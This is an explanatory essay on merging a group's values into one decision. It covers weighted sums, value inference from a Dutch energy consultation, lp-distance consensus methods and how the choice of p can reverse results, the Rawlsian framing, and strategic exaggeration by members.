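# Combining a Group's Different Values into One Decision, and the Place of Dissent

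## What a value system is, and two ways members of a group can differ

Value system aggregation merges several people's values into one set of standards by which a group can decide. A value is a standard, such as safety or cost, by which people judge options, and an option is anything the group might choose, such as a route, a law, or a way of spending a budget. The subject draws on multi-criteria decision analysis, which studies how one person chooses when several standards favor different options, and on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single choice. When a group judges options by several standards, its members can differ in how much each value matters to them and in how well they think each option serves it.

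A group could vote on its options instead of combining its members' values, but a vote doesn't record why people wanted what they voted for, and those reasons can be useful. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) uses the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a city's money. Paris runs one of the most successful schemes, and 137,622 people, about 6.5 per cent of the population, took part in 2023. Some studies suggest that participants tend to be wealthier than their neighbours. If the city also had a model of what residents in general value, it could correct for who took part. Many researchers in this area work on artificial intelligence and want automated systems to act on a population's values, but the problem is the same when a council or committee decides.

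A merged set of values also represents people who may not see their own values in it, and some of them will want to object, refuse or leave. Whether they have good grounds depends partly on what they disagree with, so this section begins with the parts of a value system and which of them people can disagree about.

### The parts of a value system

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) defines a value system as a list of values, a list of options, a table of scores and a set of weights. A score, also called an interpretation of the value, is one person's judgement of how well an option serves a value. A weight is the share of importance the person gives to a value. Each weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a person's weights sum to 1. Everyone in the group works from the same values and options, so members can differ only in their scores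 and weights.

The simplest way to get from these numbers to a ranking is the weighted sum. For each option, multiply its score on every value by the weight of that value, and add up:

total for an option = (weight of value 1 × score on value 1) + (weight of value 2 × score on value 2) + …

The option with the highest total ranks first. Other rules exist, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, rank energy policies by their closeness to an ideal option, but a weighted sum is easy to check by hand.

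The paper's introductory example has four friends choosing whether to travel by private car or car sharing. The paper numbers them 1 to 4, but here they are called Ana, Ben, Carla and David to make them easier to tell apart. The values are power, tradition and safety, and the table lists weights and scores in that order. Scores run from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and the last column gives the weighted totals.

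| Friend | Weights | Scores, private car | Scores, car sharing | Totals, car to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Carla | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 2.1 to 5.3 |
| David | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1 to 7 |

Ben gives sharing a 2 for power and the private car a 6, because someone who shares a car cannot decide at any moment where to go. He is used to carpooling and regards it as the traditional thing to do. He gives the private car only a 3 for safety because he thinks he is a poor driver. The car's total is 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6, and sharing's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4. Three of the four friends would share, one of them by a narrow margin, and Ana would drive.

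Abia and colleagues define a value system in much the same way, but they rank values by importance instead of weighting them, and they score every action twice on a scale from −1 to 1, once for doing it and once for not doing it. The two scores cannot both be positive or both negative. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a shorter version of the same paper, illustrates this with a road accident, where helping scores 1 for benevolence and failing to help scores −1. A ranking is easier to obtain than a set of weights, but it carries less information. Ben's ranking, with safety first and the other two values tied, would be the same whether safety had a weight of 0.34 or 0.98.

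### Disagreement about weights and disagreement about scores

Ana and David weight the values differently, but this doesn't affect which option each prefers. On every value, Ana scores the car at 7 and David scores it at 1, so any weights would give 7 to 1 for Ana and 1 to 7 for David. Carla's ranking doesn't depend on weights either, because she thinks sharing is better for power and tradition and no worse for safety. Persuading all three to adopt identical weights would therefore not settle their disagreement about how to travel.

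Ben is the exception. With Ana's weights and Ben's own scores, the car would win by 4.2 to 3.8. He scores the car 4 points higher than sharing on power and 2 points lower on each of the other values, so he would prefer the car whenever power had more than a third of the total weight. If a second person had Ben's scores but cared more about power, the two could disagree only about weights. They could discuss the disagreement in those terms, because they would agree on all the facts of the case and differ only over how much of one value to give up for another.

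People who agree about weights can still disagree about scores. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both consider security the most important value. One favours widespread gun ownership so that people can protect themselves, and the other favours strict gun control to limit gun violence. Asking them only to rank their values would not reveal this disagreement. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example, in which mourners from different cultures all want to show respect at a funeral, but some think this requires black clothes and others white.

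Scores can differ for several reasons, but the table of numbers does not distinguish them, and a procedure that merges the scores treats them all alike. The mourners attach different conventions to the same value. The two people in the gun example may mean different things by security, or they may mean the same thing but disagree about how guns affect the rate of violent death, in which case evidence could in principle bring them closer. Ben's low safety score for the private car reflects a fact about Ben, so a better driver could accept it as correct for him and still enter a 6 in their own row without any real disagreement.

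### Personal scores or shared scores

Before a group merges anything, it has to decide whether members keep their own scores or all adopt one table. Personal scores, as Abia and colleagues point out, keep the record close to each member's actual reasons. But someone then has to find out every member's scores as well as their weights, which means 30 scores per member with five values and six options. Members' weights also stop being directly comparable, since two people who each put half their weight on security may mean different things by it. Worst, the merged scores may match nobody's view. Suppose two people both rank security first, but one scores gun ownership at 1 for security and the other scores it at −1. The average is 0, so security no longer counts for or against gun ownership in the merged scores.

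Shared scores remove these difficulties. Only the weights have to be collected, and the merged result is easy to read. A shared table of scores is clearly reasonable for some decisions. A group choosing which road to take, for example, can measure sustainability by fuel consumption and security by the chance of an accident, and few drivers would object. But someone has to draw up the table, and it can leave out how some members see the decision.

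Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend personal scores where people's readings of a value differ a little, and shared scores where the readings are opposed, because an average of opposed scores means nothing. But shared scores are hardest to agree on when readings are opposed. They grant that in such domains everyone would first have to agree on a definition. In the dispute over guns, for example, reaching that agreement would already resolve most of the dispute.

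Abia and colleagues therefore also suggest compromises. One is to measure how widely the members' scores for each value spread, for instance by their variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and leave out any value whose spread exceeds a threshold. The merged value system is then incomplete and represents the members only on the values they interpret similarly.

The four friends' scores for the private car have a variance of 6.5 on power, 6 on tradition and 4.75 on safety. For car sharing, the figures are 6.5, 6 and 5. A threshold of 5.5 would exclude power and tradition and leave only safety. Ana places 0.8 of her total weight on those two excluded values, and Carla places 0.7. The method allows this because the threshold depends only on how far people's scores diverge, not on how much they care. If a value is contested because people care about it, excluding it removes what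 they most wanted the decision to respect.

Another compromise starts from shared scores and splits the contested value in two. Security would become public security and private security (called personal security in the shorter paper). Everyone could then use the same table of scores, with supporters of gun control giving more weight to public security and supporters of gun ownership giving more to private security. This turns a disagreement about scores into one about weights, which is easier to state and to bargain over. The split works when people had been using one word for two things, but it helps less when they disagree about effects. Someone who believes that a gun in the house makes its owner less safe, for example, will not accept a table in which gun ownership scores high on private security. Each split also adds to the list of values that need weights.

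### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, a weight is a rate of exchange between scales. Ben's weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for power imply that one more point of safety makes up for the loss of three points of power. The 0.6 does not by itself measure how much safety matters to Ben, because the correct weight depends on the range that each scale covers. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa make this point in the standard account, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), where they call the weights scaling constants.

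A buyer choosing among cars that cost between 20,000 and 21,000 euros should give price a small weight, no matter how careful they are with money, because the prices differ by at most 1,000 euros. If the prices ranged from 20,000 to 60,000 euros, the same buyer with the same attitude to money should give price a much larger weight.

The same thing happens to Ben if the friends change their scale. Suppose they score safety from 1 to 13, with each old point counting as two new ones. Ben's safety scores of 3 and 5 become 5 and 9. To keep Ben's trade-offs the same, each new safety point has to count for half as much as an old one. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.29 for power, 0.29 for tradition and 0.43 for safety. Ben's weight on safety has fallen from 0.60 to 0.43, even though Ben's preferences haven't changed.

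This is simple record-keeping for one person but a serious obstacle for a group, because "worst" and "best" on a scale from 1 to 7 have no fixed meaning. If Ana's 1 for safety stands for an uncomfortable journey and Carla's stands for a fatal crash, then Ana's weight of 0.2 and Carla's of 0.3 are in different units, and their average is meaningless. A group can fix part of this by describing both ends of every scale in words that all members share. But no description can settle the older question of whether the step from worst to best matters as much to one person as to another.

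Research on value systems mostly doesn't treat weights as rates of exchange between values. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explain them as relative priorities, such as how much safety matters overall. Lera-Leri and colleagues move further still from a rate of exchange when they estimate value systems for European countries. They measure a country's degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its respondents who say that religion is important in their lives, which is 0.32 for Switzerland and 0.94 for Georgia. This share may well be a sensible summary of a country, but it doesn't measure how much of one value any Swiss or Georgian would give up for the other.

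### Finding out what people value

People do not usually know their own weights and scores, so these often have to be inferred. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term value inference for the whole process of deriving a group's merged value system from people's behaviour, and divides it into three steps. Identification finds the values that bear on the decision, estimation works out each person's value system, and aggregation merges the individual systems into one for the group.

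Liscio and colleagues object to using questionnaires to save time on the first two steps. They argue that psychologists' lists of human values are too general to guide a concrete decision, and that direct survey questions about values tend to produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. Priorities also change with the setting, so someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic. Liscio and colleagues conclude that researchers should observe people's actions together with the justifications people give for them.

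Actions alone don't reveal enough about the values behind them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household that has installed solar panels. The household may have done so for sustainability, lower bills, both or neither. The paper extends *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), which tried to combine choices with written reasons in a real public consultation. The resulting data have become a standard test case for merging value systems.

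### The Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation

Súdwest-Fryslân, in the north of the Netherlands, is the country's largest municipality by area. Wind projects there had led to conflict between energy companies, the municipality and residents, and in 2020 the municipality asked residents to help shape its energy policy up to 2030. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes the process. On 7 March, 45 residents met with experts and moderators and drafted six policy options. Between 10 April and 17 May, anyone in the municipality could compare the options online, divide 100 points among them and write down their reasons for each option they had given points to, a format called Participatory Value Evaluation. Twelve residents then turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council adopted unanimously in September.

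Itten and Mouter count 1,356 participants, or 1.8 per cent of residents aged 14 and over; the papers on estimation give 1,376. Women made up 26 per cent of participants. Highly educated people made up 62 per cent, against 26 per cent in the municipality as a whole. Any value systems found in the data describe only the 876 participants who wrote at least one motivation.

These 876 people wrote 3,229 motivations. Four annotators read them, marked the words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18 values. To keep the analysis manageable, Siebert and colleagues used only the five that occurred at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone takes charge and gives clarity), cooperation, and self-determination (residents make their own decisions about renewable energy).

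They then built a common starting table of scores, with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. A value counted as relevant if at least 20 motivations for that option, across all participants, had mentioned it. The table below gives this grid as Liscio and colleagues print it in 2024, next to the average points that Itten and Mouter report for each option. (The 2022 paper has a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation, although the annotators found only 17 mentions.)

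| Option | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 31.59 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.36 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The market decides | 9.93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus on storage | 13.89 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
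| Become an energy supplier for the country | 5.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest estimate uses only the points. It scores each value by adding up the points that a participant gave to the options for which that value is relevant. If someone assigns 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, going down the table, the values rank in the order cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80), nature and landscape (70), leadership (60) and self-determination (30). The flaw is that cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it always scores 100 and every participant appears to put it first or joint first.

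To correct this, Siebert and colleagues turned to the written motivations. They drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding. If values shaped a choice, they should appear in the reasons a person gives for it. Where points and reasons conflict, the reasons take priority. The procedure applies this idea in three stages.

1. It compares a participant's motivations for different options. Someone who defends municipal leadership by citing leadership, and residents' own projects by citing self-determination, seems to rank each of these values above the other. The procedure resolves this by setting self-determination to 0 for the first option and leadership to 0 for the second, in that person's copy of the table.
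2. It compares motivations with the ranking so far. If someone supports storage and writes only about cooperation, while the ranking puts cost-effectiveness above cooperation, the procedure sets cost-effectiveness to 0 for storage.
3. It breaks ties. Points of 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, applied to the starting table, leave leadership and cooperation level at 80. If any of the person's motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation moves ahead.

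Each participant ends up with a ranking of the five values and a personal table of ones and zeros. The starting table contains 21 ones, and the average participant has about 16 left after all three stages.

To test the method, two evaluators who knew the consultation, but not the methods under test, read participants' points and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined procedure matched them 2.64 times as often as the estimate from points alone, according to the 2024 paper; the 2022 version had reported 3.31 times. The written motivations clearly help, and they may account for nearly all of the improvement, because a simple count of how often each value occurs in a person's motivations performed almost as well as the full procedure.

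The two evaluators both judged 269 of the comparisons and gave the same answer in 122 of them, or 45 per cent. These were probably harder cases than most, because the researchers had picked pairs on which their methods diverged, but two informed readers who disagree more often than not make a weak standard of accuracy. The principle behind the method is also open to question. Some psychologists hold that people reach moral judgements by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, the motivation a participant gives may be what sounds good in a public consultation. Liscio and colleagues reply that they study valuing as a form of deliberation, to support public participation, and are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. They also think the best check would be to ask the participants themselves.

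The estimates are also cruder than the value systems of the four friends. A ranking gives the order of the values but not the distances between them. The annotators marked a value only where it supported an option, so a 0 can mean that the option harms the value or has no bearing on it. A resident who thinks large-scale generation ruins the landscape and one who thinks the landscape is irrelevant would both have a 0 in that cell. These data therefore cannot show the kind of opposition found in the gun example, where one person is at 1 and another at −1.

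The last step of value inference is aggregation, and researchers have since merged the 876 value systems both into a single consensus and into several groups. The methods are based on three ways of finding the middle of a set of numbers. The four friends scored the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety. The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of scores. Here it is 3, and it would still be 3 if Ana lowered her 7 to a 4. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are, which is 3.5. The midrange is halfway between the lowest and highest scores, which is 4, and it would stay the same if Ben and Carla changed their scores to anything between David's 1 and Ana's 7.

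## Computing the value system nearest to everyone

A value system is a list of weights and scores, so a group can treat each member's value system as a point in space, with one coordinate per number, and look for the point nearest to all of them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed this way of merging value systems and tried it on survey data from 34 European countries. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues returned to the European data and added the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. There are many ways to measure nearness to a whole group, and in both cases the choice of measure changed the result.

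### The distance formula

The measure comes from Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who developed it to merge rankings and pairwise comparisons. It takes the gap between each member's entry and the consensus entry, raises the gap to a power p, and adds everything up:

distance = [sum over all members and entries of (influence × |member's entry − consensus entry|^p)]^(1/p)

The consensus is the set of entries that minimizes this distance. A member's influence sets how much that member counts, and is separate from the weights the member gives to values. It might be 1 for everyone or, if the members are countries, each country's share of the population.

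The parameter p can be any number from 1 upwards, and it sets how heavily large gaps count. At p = 1, one gap of 4 counts as much as four gaps of 1. At p = 2 it counts as much as sixteen of them, and at p = 3 as much as sixty-four. As p grows without limit, everything except the largest gap drops out, and the formula becomes:

distance = the largest |member's entry − consensus entry|

González-Pachón and Romero call the consensus at p = 1 utilitarian and the consensus at p = infinity egalitarian, and Lera-Leri and colleagues keep these names. (They leave out a third principle, equity, which the earlier work calls Marxian, because it often has no solution.)

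The method runs twice, once on the scores and once on the weights or rankings of values. This lets a group choose a different p for each run, but neither run takes into account how a member's values relate to that member's scores, so the merged result can go against a preference that every member shares.

Lera-Leri and colleagues show that each run is an ℓp-regression, a standard problem in statistics. Ordinary regression fits a line to data by keeping the gaps between them small. Here the data are all the members' tables, written end to end in one column, b, and the regression fits a single table, x, to them. A matrix A makes one copy of x for each member, scaled by the member's influence to the power 1/p, so that the copies line up with b. The consensus is the x that minimises ‖Ax − b‖_p, the p-distance between the two columns. In the 2022 European study, b has 272 entries and x has eight.

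This step makes it practical to compute a consensus at more values of p. González-Pachón and Romero could do so only at p = 1 and p = infinity, where linear programming works. At p = 2 there is an exact formula, and for every other p, an algorithm called iteratively reweighted least squares repeatedly computes a weighted mean. When p is above 2, each round gives more weight to the reports furthest from the previous answer. A small group doesn't need these methods, because the entries don't affect one another and the members can work out each one separately.

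### Why the answer is a median, a mean or a midrange

The four friends scored the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety. The table below compares three candidates for the consensus score.

| Consensus score | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (median) | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 3.5 (mean) | 7 | 19 | 3.5 |
| 4 (midrange) | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Each candidate is best by one measure. At p = 1, moving the consensus up a little brings it closer to each person above it and takes it further from each person below it by the same amount. This reduces the total distance as long as more people are above than below, however far away they are, so the best consensus is the median.

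At p = 2, each member's pull grows in proportion to the gap. The pulls from above and below balance at the mean, where the gaps on the two sides have equal totals. If members differ in influence, the pulls balance at the weighted mean. At p = infinity, only the furthest member matters. Moving towards that member helps until someone on the other side is equally far away, which happens at the midrange, halfway between the two extremes. Values of p between 2 and infinity give answers between the mean and the midrange. At p = 3, for example, the consensus score is about 3.87.

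### A consensus for the four friends

The same calculation works for all of the four friends' scores and weights. Entries are in the order power, tradition, safety, and each median is the midpoint of the two middle reports.

| Rule | Scores, private car | Scores, car sharing | Weights | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 4 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 4, 3, 3.5 | 4, 5, 4 | 0.35, 0.275, 0.375 | 1 |
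| Midrange | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.05 |

With mean weights and mean scores, car sharing beats the private car by 4.28 to 3.54. This is plausible, since three of the four friends prefer to share.

The midranges give a tie. Ana and David hold opposite extremes on every score, so the midpoint is always 4, and both options total 4 whatever the weights are. Ben's and Carla's scores have no effect. Even if both had given the car a 1 on everything, driving and sharing would still tie under the egalitarian consensus.

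A person's weights must sum to 1, but the medians of the weights sum to 0.95 and the midranges to 1.05. Means always sum to 1, so this problem doesn't arise at p = 2. It also doesn't arise in the two published case studies, because one merges rankings and the other has only two values, whose shares sum to 1 by definition. A group with three or more weighted values has to look for the nearest consensus weights among those that sum to 1.

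For the four friends, many sets of weights meet the condition equally well. At p = 1, any weights that sum to 1 meet it if power is between 0.3 and 0.4, tradition between 0.2 and 0.3, and safety between 0.3 and 0.4. The mean weights qualify, and so do David's weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. David's weights are also among the best at p = infinity, where every set of weights leaves at least one gap of 0.2 or more.

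This freedom can decide the outcome. In a group with an even number of members, every number between the two middle reports has the same sum of gaps. The car's consensus score for power can therefore be anything from 2 to 6, and so can car sharing's. Suppose the friends choose scores of 6, 3 and 3 for the car and 2, 5 and 3 for sharing, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. These are all valid utilitarian consensus values, and the car wins by 4.2 to 3. If they instead choose the midpoint for each score and weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which are just as close to the members, sharing wins by 4.6 to 3.05. So a group using p = 1 also needs a tie-breaking rule, which it should choose before seeing the reports.

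### Results from the energy consultation

For the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, Lera-Leri and colleagues merged 795 value systems, fewer than the 876 that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used later. All participants had equal influence. The data contain rankings instead of weights, so the method merges the position of each value, from 1 for the most important to 5 for the least. Tied values share a position, and two values count as tied in the consensus if their positions differ by 0.05 or less.

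| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature share first place. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature second, and the other three tie. At p = infinity, all five values tie at position 3. The council can learn nothing about the residents from this last result, because a value is placed at 3 whenever at least one person ranks it first and another ranks it last. This will nearly always happen in a group of 795 people.

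The consensus is even less informative for the scores, which record whether a value is relevant to an option. At p = 2 it is a table of averages, so each entry is the share of participants who have a 1 there. The largest shares are 45.2 per cent for leadership under "the municipality takes the lead", 39.6 per cent for self-determination under "residents do it themselves", and 34.9 per cent for nature and landscape under large-scale generation. No share reaches half, so at p = 1 every entry is 0. At p = infinity every entry is 0.5, because for each value and option at least one participant has a 1 and at least one has a 0.

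Neither extreme can help the council choose, because all six options would total 0 at p = 1 and 0.5 at p = infinity, whatever weights it gave to the values. The participants did prefer some options to others. They gave municipal leadership about six times as many points as becoming an energy supplier for the country. The averages at p = 2 keep some of this information. With equal weights on the five values, municipal leadership totals 0.158, residents' own projects 0.156 and large-scale generation 0.104, and no other option exceeds 0.053. These three options also received the most points, in the same order.

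The zeros at p = 1 seem to depend on how the tables record values that people didn't mention. In the procedure of Siebert and colleagues, the average participant ends with about 16 ones in a table of 30 entries. If the 795 tables had looked like that, more than half of the entries would have been ones, so at least one value would have had a majority for some option. But the averages that Lera-Leri and colleagues print add up to fewer than three ones per person. Their tables appear to record only the values that people mentioned in their written reasons, and most people gave only one or two reasons. Most people therefore had a zero for any given entry, and the median was zero throughout, as if they had judged that no value is relevant to any option.

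Lera-Leri and colleagues also measure the trade-off in moving from p = 1 to p = infinity. For the rankings, the largest gap between any participant and the consensus falls from 3 positions to 2, while the average gap rises by up to 8 per cent, so the most distant people gain a good deal and the rest lose little. For the scores, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rises from about 0.09 to 0.5, leaving everyone equally far from a table that represents nobody. The paper describes this rise in the average as sevenfold, although its averages imply a factor of about 5.4.

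### Results from the European Values Study

The European data cover two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is again the share of its respondents who call religion important, and permissiveness gets the rest. Two actions, parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce, each have a score from −1 to 1 for each value. The score for religiosity is the average opinion of the country's religious respondents, and the score for permissiveness is the average opinion of the others. This roughly measures how well an action serves a value, and the 2022 paper presents the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

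The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity. Above 0.5, religiosity comes first, and below 0.5, permissiveness does.

| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, Europe prefers permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3 and above. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the first result to the size of Germany, France and Great Britain, which all lean towards permissiveness, and the second to the pull of countries with extreme views. The survey opinions and each country's influence are the same at every p.

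A second reversal comes earlier. Multiplying the consensus scores by the consensus preferences gives homosexual parenthood a total of about 0.11 at p = 1 and −0.03 at p = 2. A policymaker who took the median (p = 1) would therefore conclude that Europeans on balance approve, while one who took the mean (p = 2) would conclude that they disapprove. The total for divorce stays positive but shrinks from 0.33 at p = 1 to 0.08 at p = infinity.

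The figure of 0.58 at p = infinity is the midpoint between the highest preference for religiosity, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The other 32 countries could hold any views between these two without changing it. Population no longer matters either, which is why the two columns end at the same number. Georgia helps to set the European consensus at p = infinity with about 4 million people, while Germany has no effect on it with more than 80 million. The formula multiplies each member's gaps by influence^(1/p). If one country has 20 times the influence of another, its gaps are multiplied by 20 times as much at p = 1, but only about 1.35 times as much at p = 10, and the difference vanishes as p grows.

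The result at p = 1 with equal influence is not unique. Of the 34 countries, 17 have a preference below 0.5 and 17 above. The middle two are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them gives the same minimum sum of gaps. The papers report 0.504 and conclude that religiosity narrowly comes first, but 0.49 would fit the data equally well and put permissiveness first.

Something similar happens at p = infinity. The formula limits only the largest gap in the table, so an entry where countries differ less can change within a range without affecting the distance. For divorce and permissiveness, the 2022 paper gives a consensus score of 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both are correct solutions for the same data, as is any number from about −0.02 to 0.32. The formula requires a midrange only for the entry with the widest spread, in this case homosexual parenthood and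 permissiveness. Using the midrange for every entry is a sensible convention, but a group has to adopt it separately.

### Choosing p

Since p can reverse a result, someone has to justify the choice of p. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest plotting how far each consensus lies from the two extremes. The two distances are equal at a value of p they call the transition point. A smaller p leans utilitarian and a larger p leans egalitarian. The transition point is about 3 for the energy data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. They also look for the value of p beyond which the consensus hardly changes. This is 13 for the energy rankings, 15 for the energy scores, and 6 or 7 for the European data.

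These numbers show that the effect of a given p depends on the data set. A p of 8 gives practically the same result as infinity for the European countries, but not for the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân. The transition point can also differ between the two runs of the method. In the 2022 study with influence by population, p = 2.5 leans egalitarian for the scores and slightly utilitarian for the preferences. The plots are therefore useful to a group that already knows whether it wants to lean utilitarian or egalitarian. They aren't a reason to lean either way, and a consensus halfway between the two extremes isn't necessarily fair.

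Abia and colleagues instead advise choosing p to suit the situation. They recommend p = 1 when people's values are fairly similar, or when the organisers want to limit the effect of a few participants trying to sabotage the process. They recommend p = infinity when a minority needs protection, as when people with disabilities want a city to replace stairs with ramps. If richer residents take part in a participatory budget more often than poorer ones, for example, they suggest that some intermediate p would raise the poorer residents' influence just enough to correct for this.

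But p is the wrong tool for that last job, because raising it gives more say to people whose values are unusual. A rich resident with eccentric values would gain a lot from a higher p, while poorer residents whose values are close to the average would gain nothing. If poorer residents take part half as often as they should, the organisers can correct for it directly by doubling the influence of the poorer residents who did take part.

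Another way to choose p is to ask the members. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, collect people's preferences between utilitarian and egalitarian principles and derive p from them. This is circular, because merging those preferences also requires a p. To avoid this, they merge the preferences repeatedly, starting at p = 1 and raising p by 0.1 each time until the result settles, and then pick the p whose result is closest to the average.

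Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the idea on data from the 2016 European Social Survey, with countries as the members, hedonism and tradition as the values, and an EU-wide social benefit scheme as the action. Their method gave p = 2.5. They then found which of five consensuses was nearest to each country's own value system. The consensus at p = 2.5 was nearest for 10 countries, the one at the transition point of 2.2 for 7, and the one at p = 1 for 4. The consensus at p = 10 and the one from a method that uses several values of p at once were each nearest for one country.

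This is modest support for asking people. The consensus view of the benefit scheme was between −0.02 and 0 under all five methods, so p hardly mattered to the decision. When Trevorrow and Ajmeri repeated the test with eight artificial sets of opinions about principles, the transition point, which ignores those opinions, did better in seven. The survey question used to represent people's principles was also only distantly related to them. It asked whether differences in standards of living should be small in a fair society, but someone can want equal incomes without wanting a group's values to be set halfway between its two most extreme members.

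### Whether p = infinity is Rawlsian

Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the consensus at p = infinity as the point of maximum fairness and link it to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Abia and colleagues call it Rawlsian. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Under both his principle and the formula, an arrangement is judged by how it treats the person it treats worst, and large benefits to many people cannot make up for that person's loss.

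They differ over who that person is. Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The formula measures how far a person's value system is from the consensus. A poor resident with ordinary values is close to the consensus, so the formula gives them no special weight. A millionaire who thinks that public money should never go to nature or cooperation is far away, so the formula moves the consensus towards the millionaire. In the European data, the formula protects Georgia and Czechia in this way only because they are, respectively, the most and least religious countries in the sample.

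The ramp example shows how easily the two ideas are confused. People who can't use stairs have a strong claim to ramps because of how stairs affect their lives. They may also give accessibility an unusually high weight, in which case a high p will help them. But if they had modest expectations and gave it an average weight, their claim would be just as strong, and p = infinity would not help them.

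Two members can be equally far from the consensus and still fare differently under the decision. Under the midranges, Ana and David are each 3 points away from every consensus score, and the result is a tie. If the friends settle it by tossing a coin, one of the two will get exactly the journey they wanted and the other will get the opposite, although the formula counts them as equally well served. And because the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues uses the distance on each score separately, a member who is 3 points away on one score counts for more at p = infinity than a member who is 2 points away on all six. Abia and colleagues avoid this by first measuring each member's overall distance from the consensus.

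The name "utilitarian" can also mislead. Minimising the sum of gaps maximises total welfare only if welfare falls in proportion to the gaps, at the same rate for every person and every entry. "Median" and "midrange" are plainer names that describe what the method computes without adding a moral theory.

### When members misstate their values

All of this assumes that members report their values honestly. A member who knows how the values are merged may get a result closer to their own by exaggerating. With the midrange, one exaggerated report can be enough to change the outcome. If Czechia had reported a preference for religiosity of 0 instead of 0.22, the egalitarian consensus would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.47, and permissiveness would have come first for all of Europe. The median would not have moved, because Czechia was already below it.

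Exaggeration also works against the mean, though less strongly. Carla's true weights are 0.5 for power, 0.2 for tradition and 0.3 for safety. If she claims 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean weights become 0.425, 0.25 and 0.325, which halves their total distance from her true weights, from 0.30 to 0.15. In a large group, one person has little effect. Among 795 residents, nobody can shift a value's mean position by more than about 0.005. Exaggeration can't shift the midrange in that group either, but only because other residents already occupy both ends of every scale.

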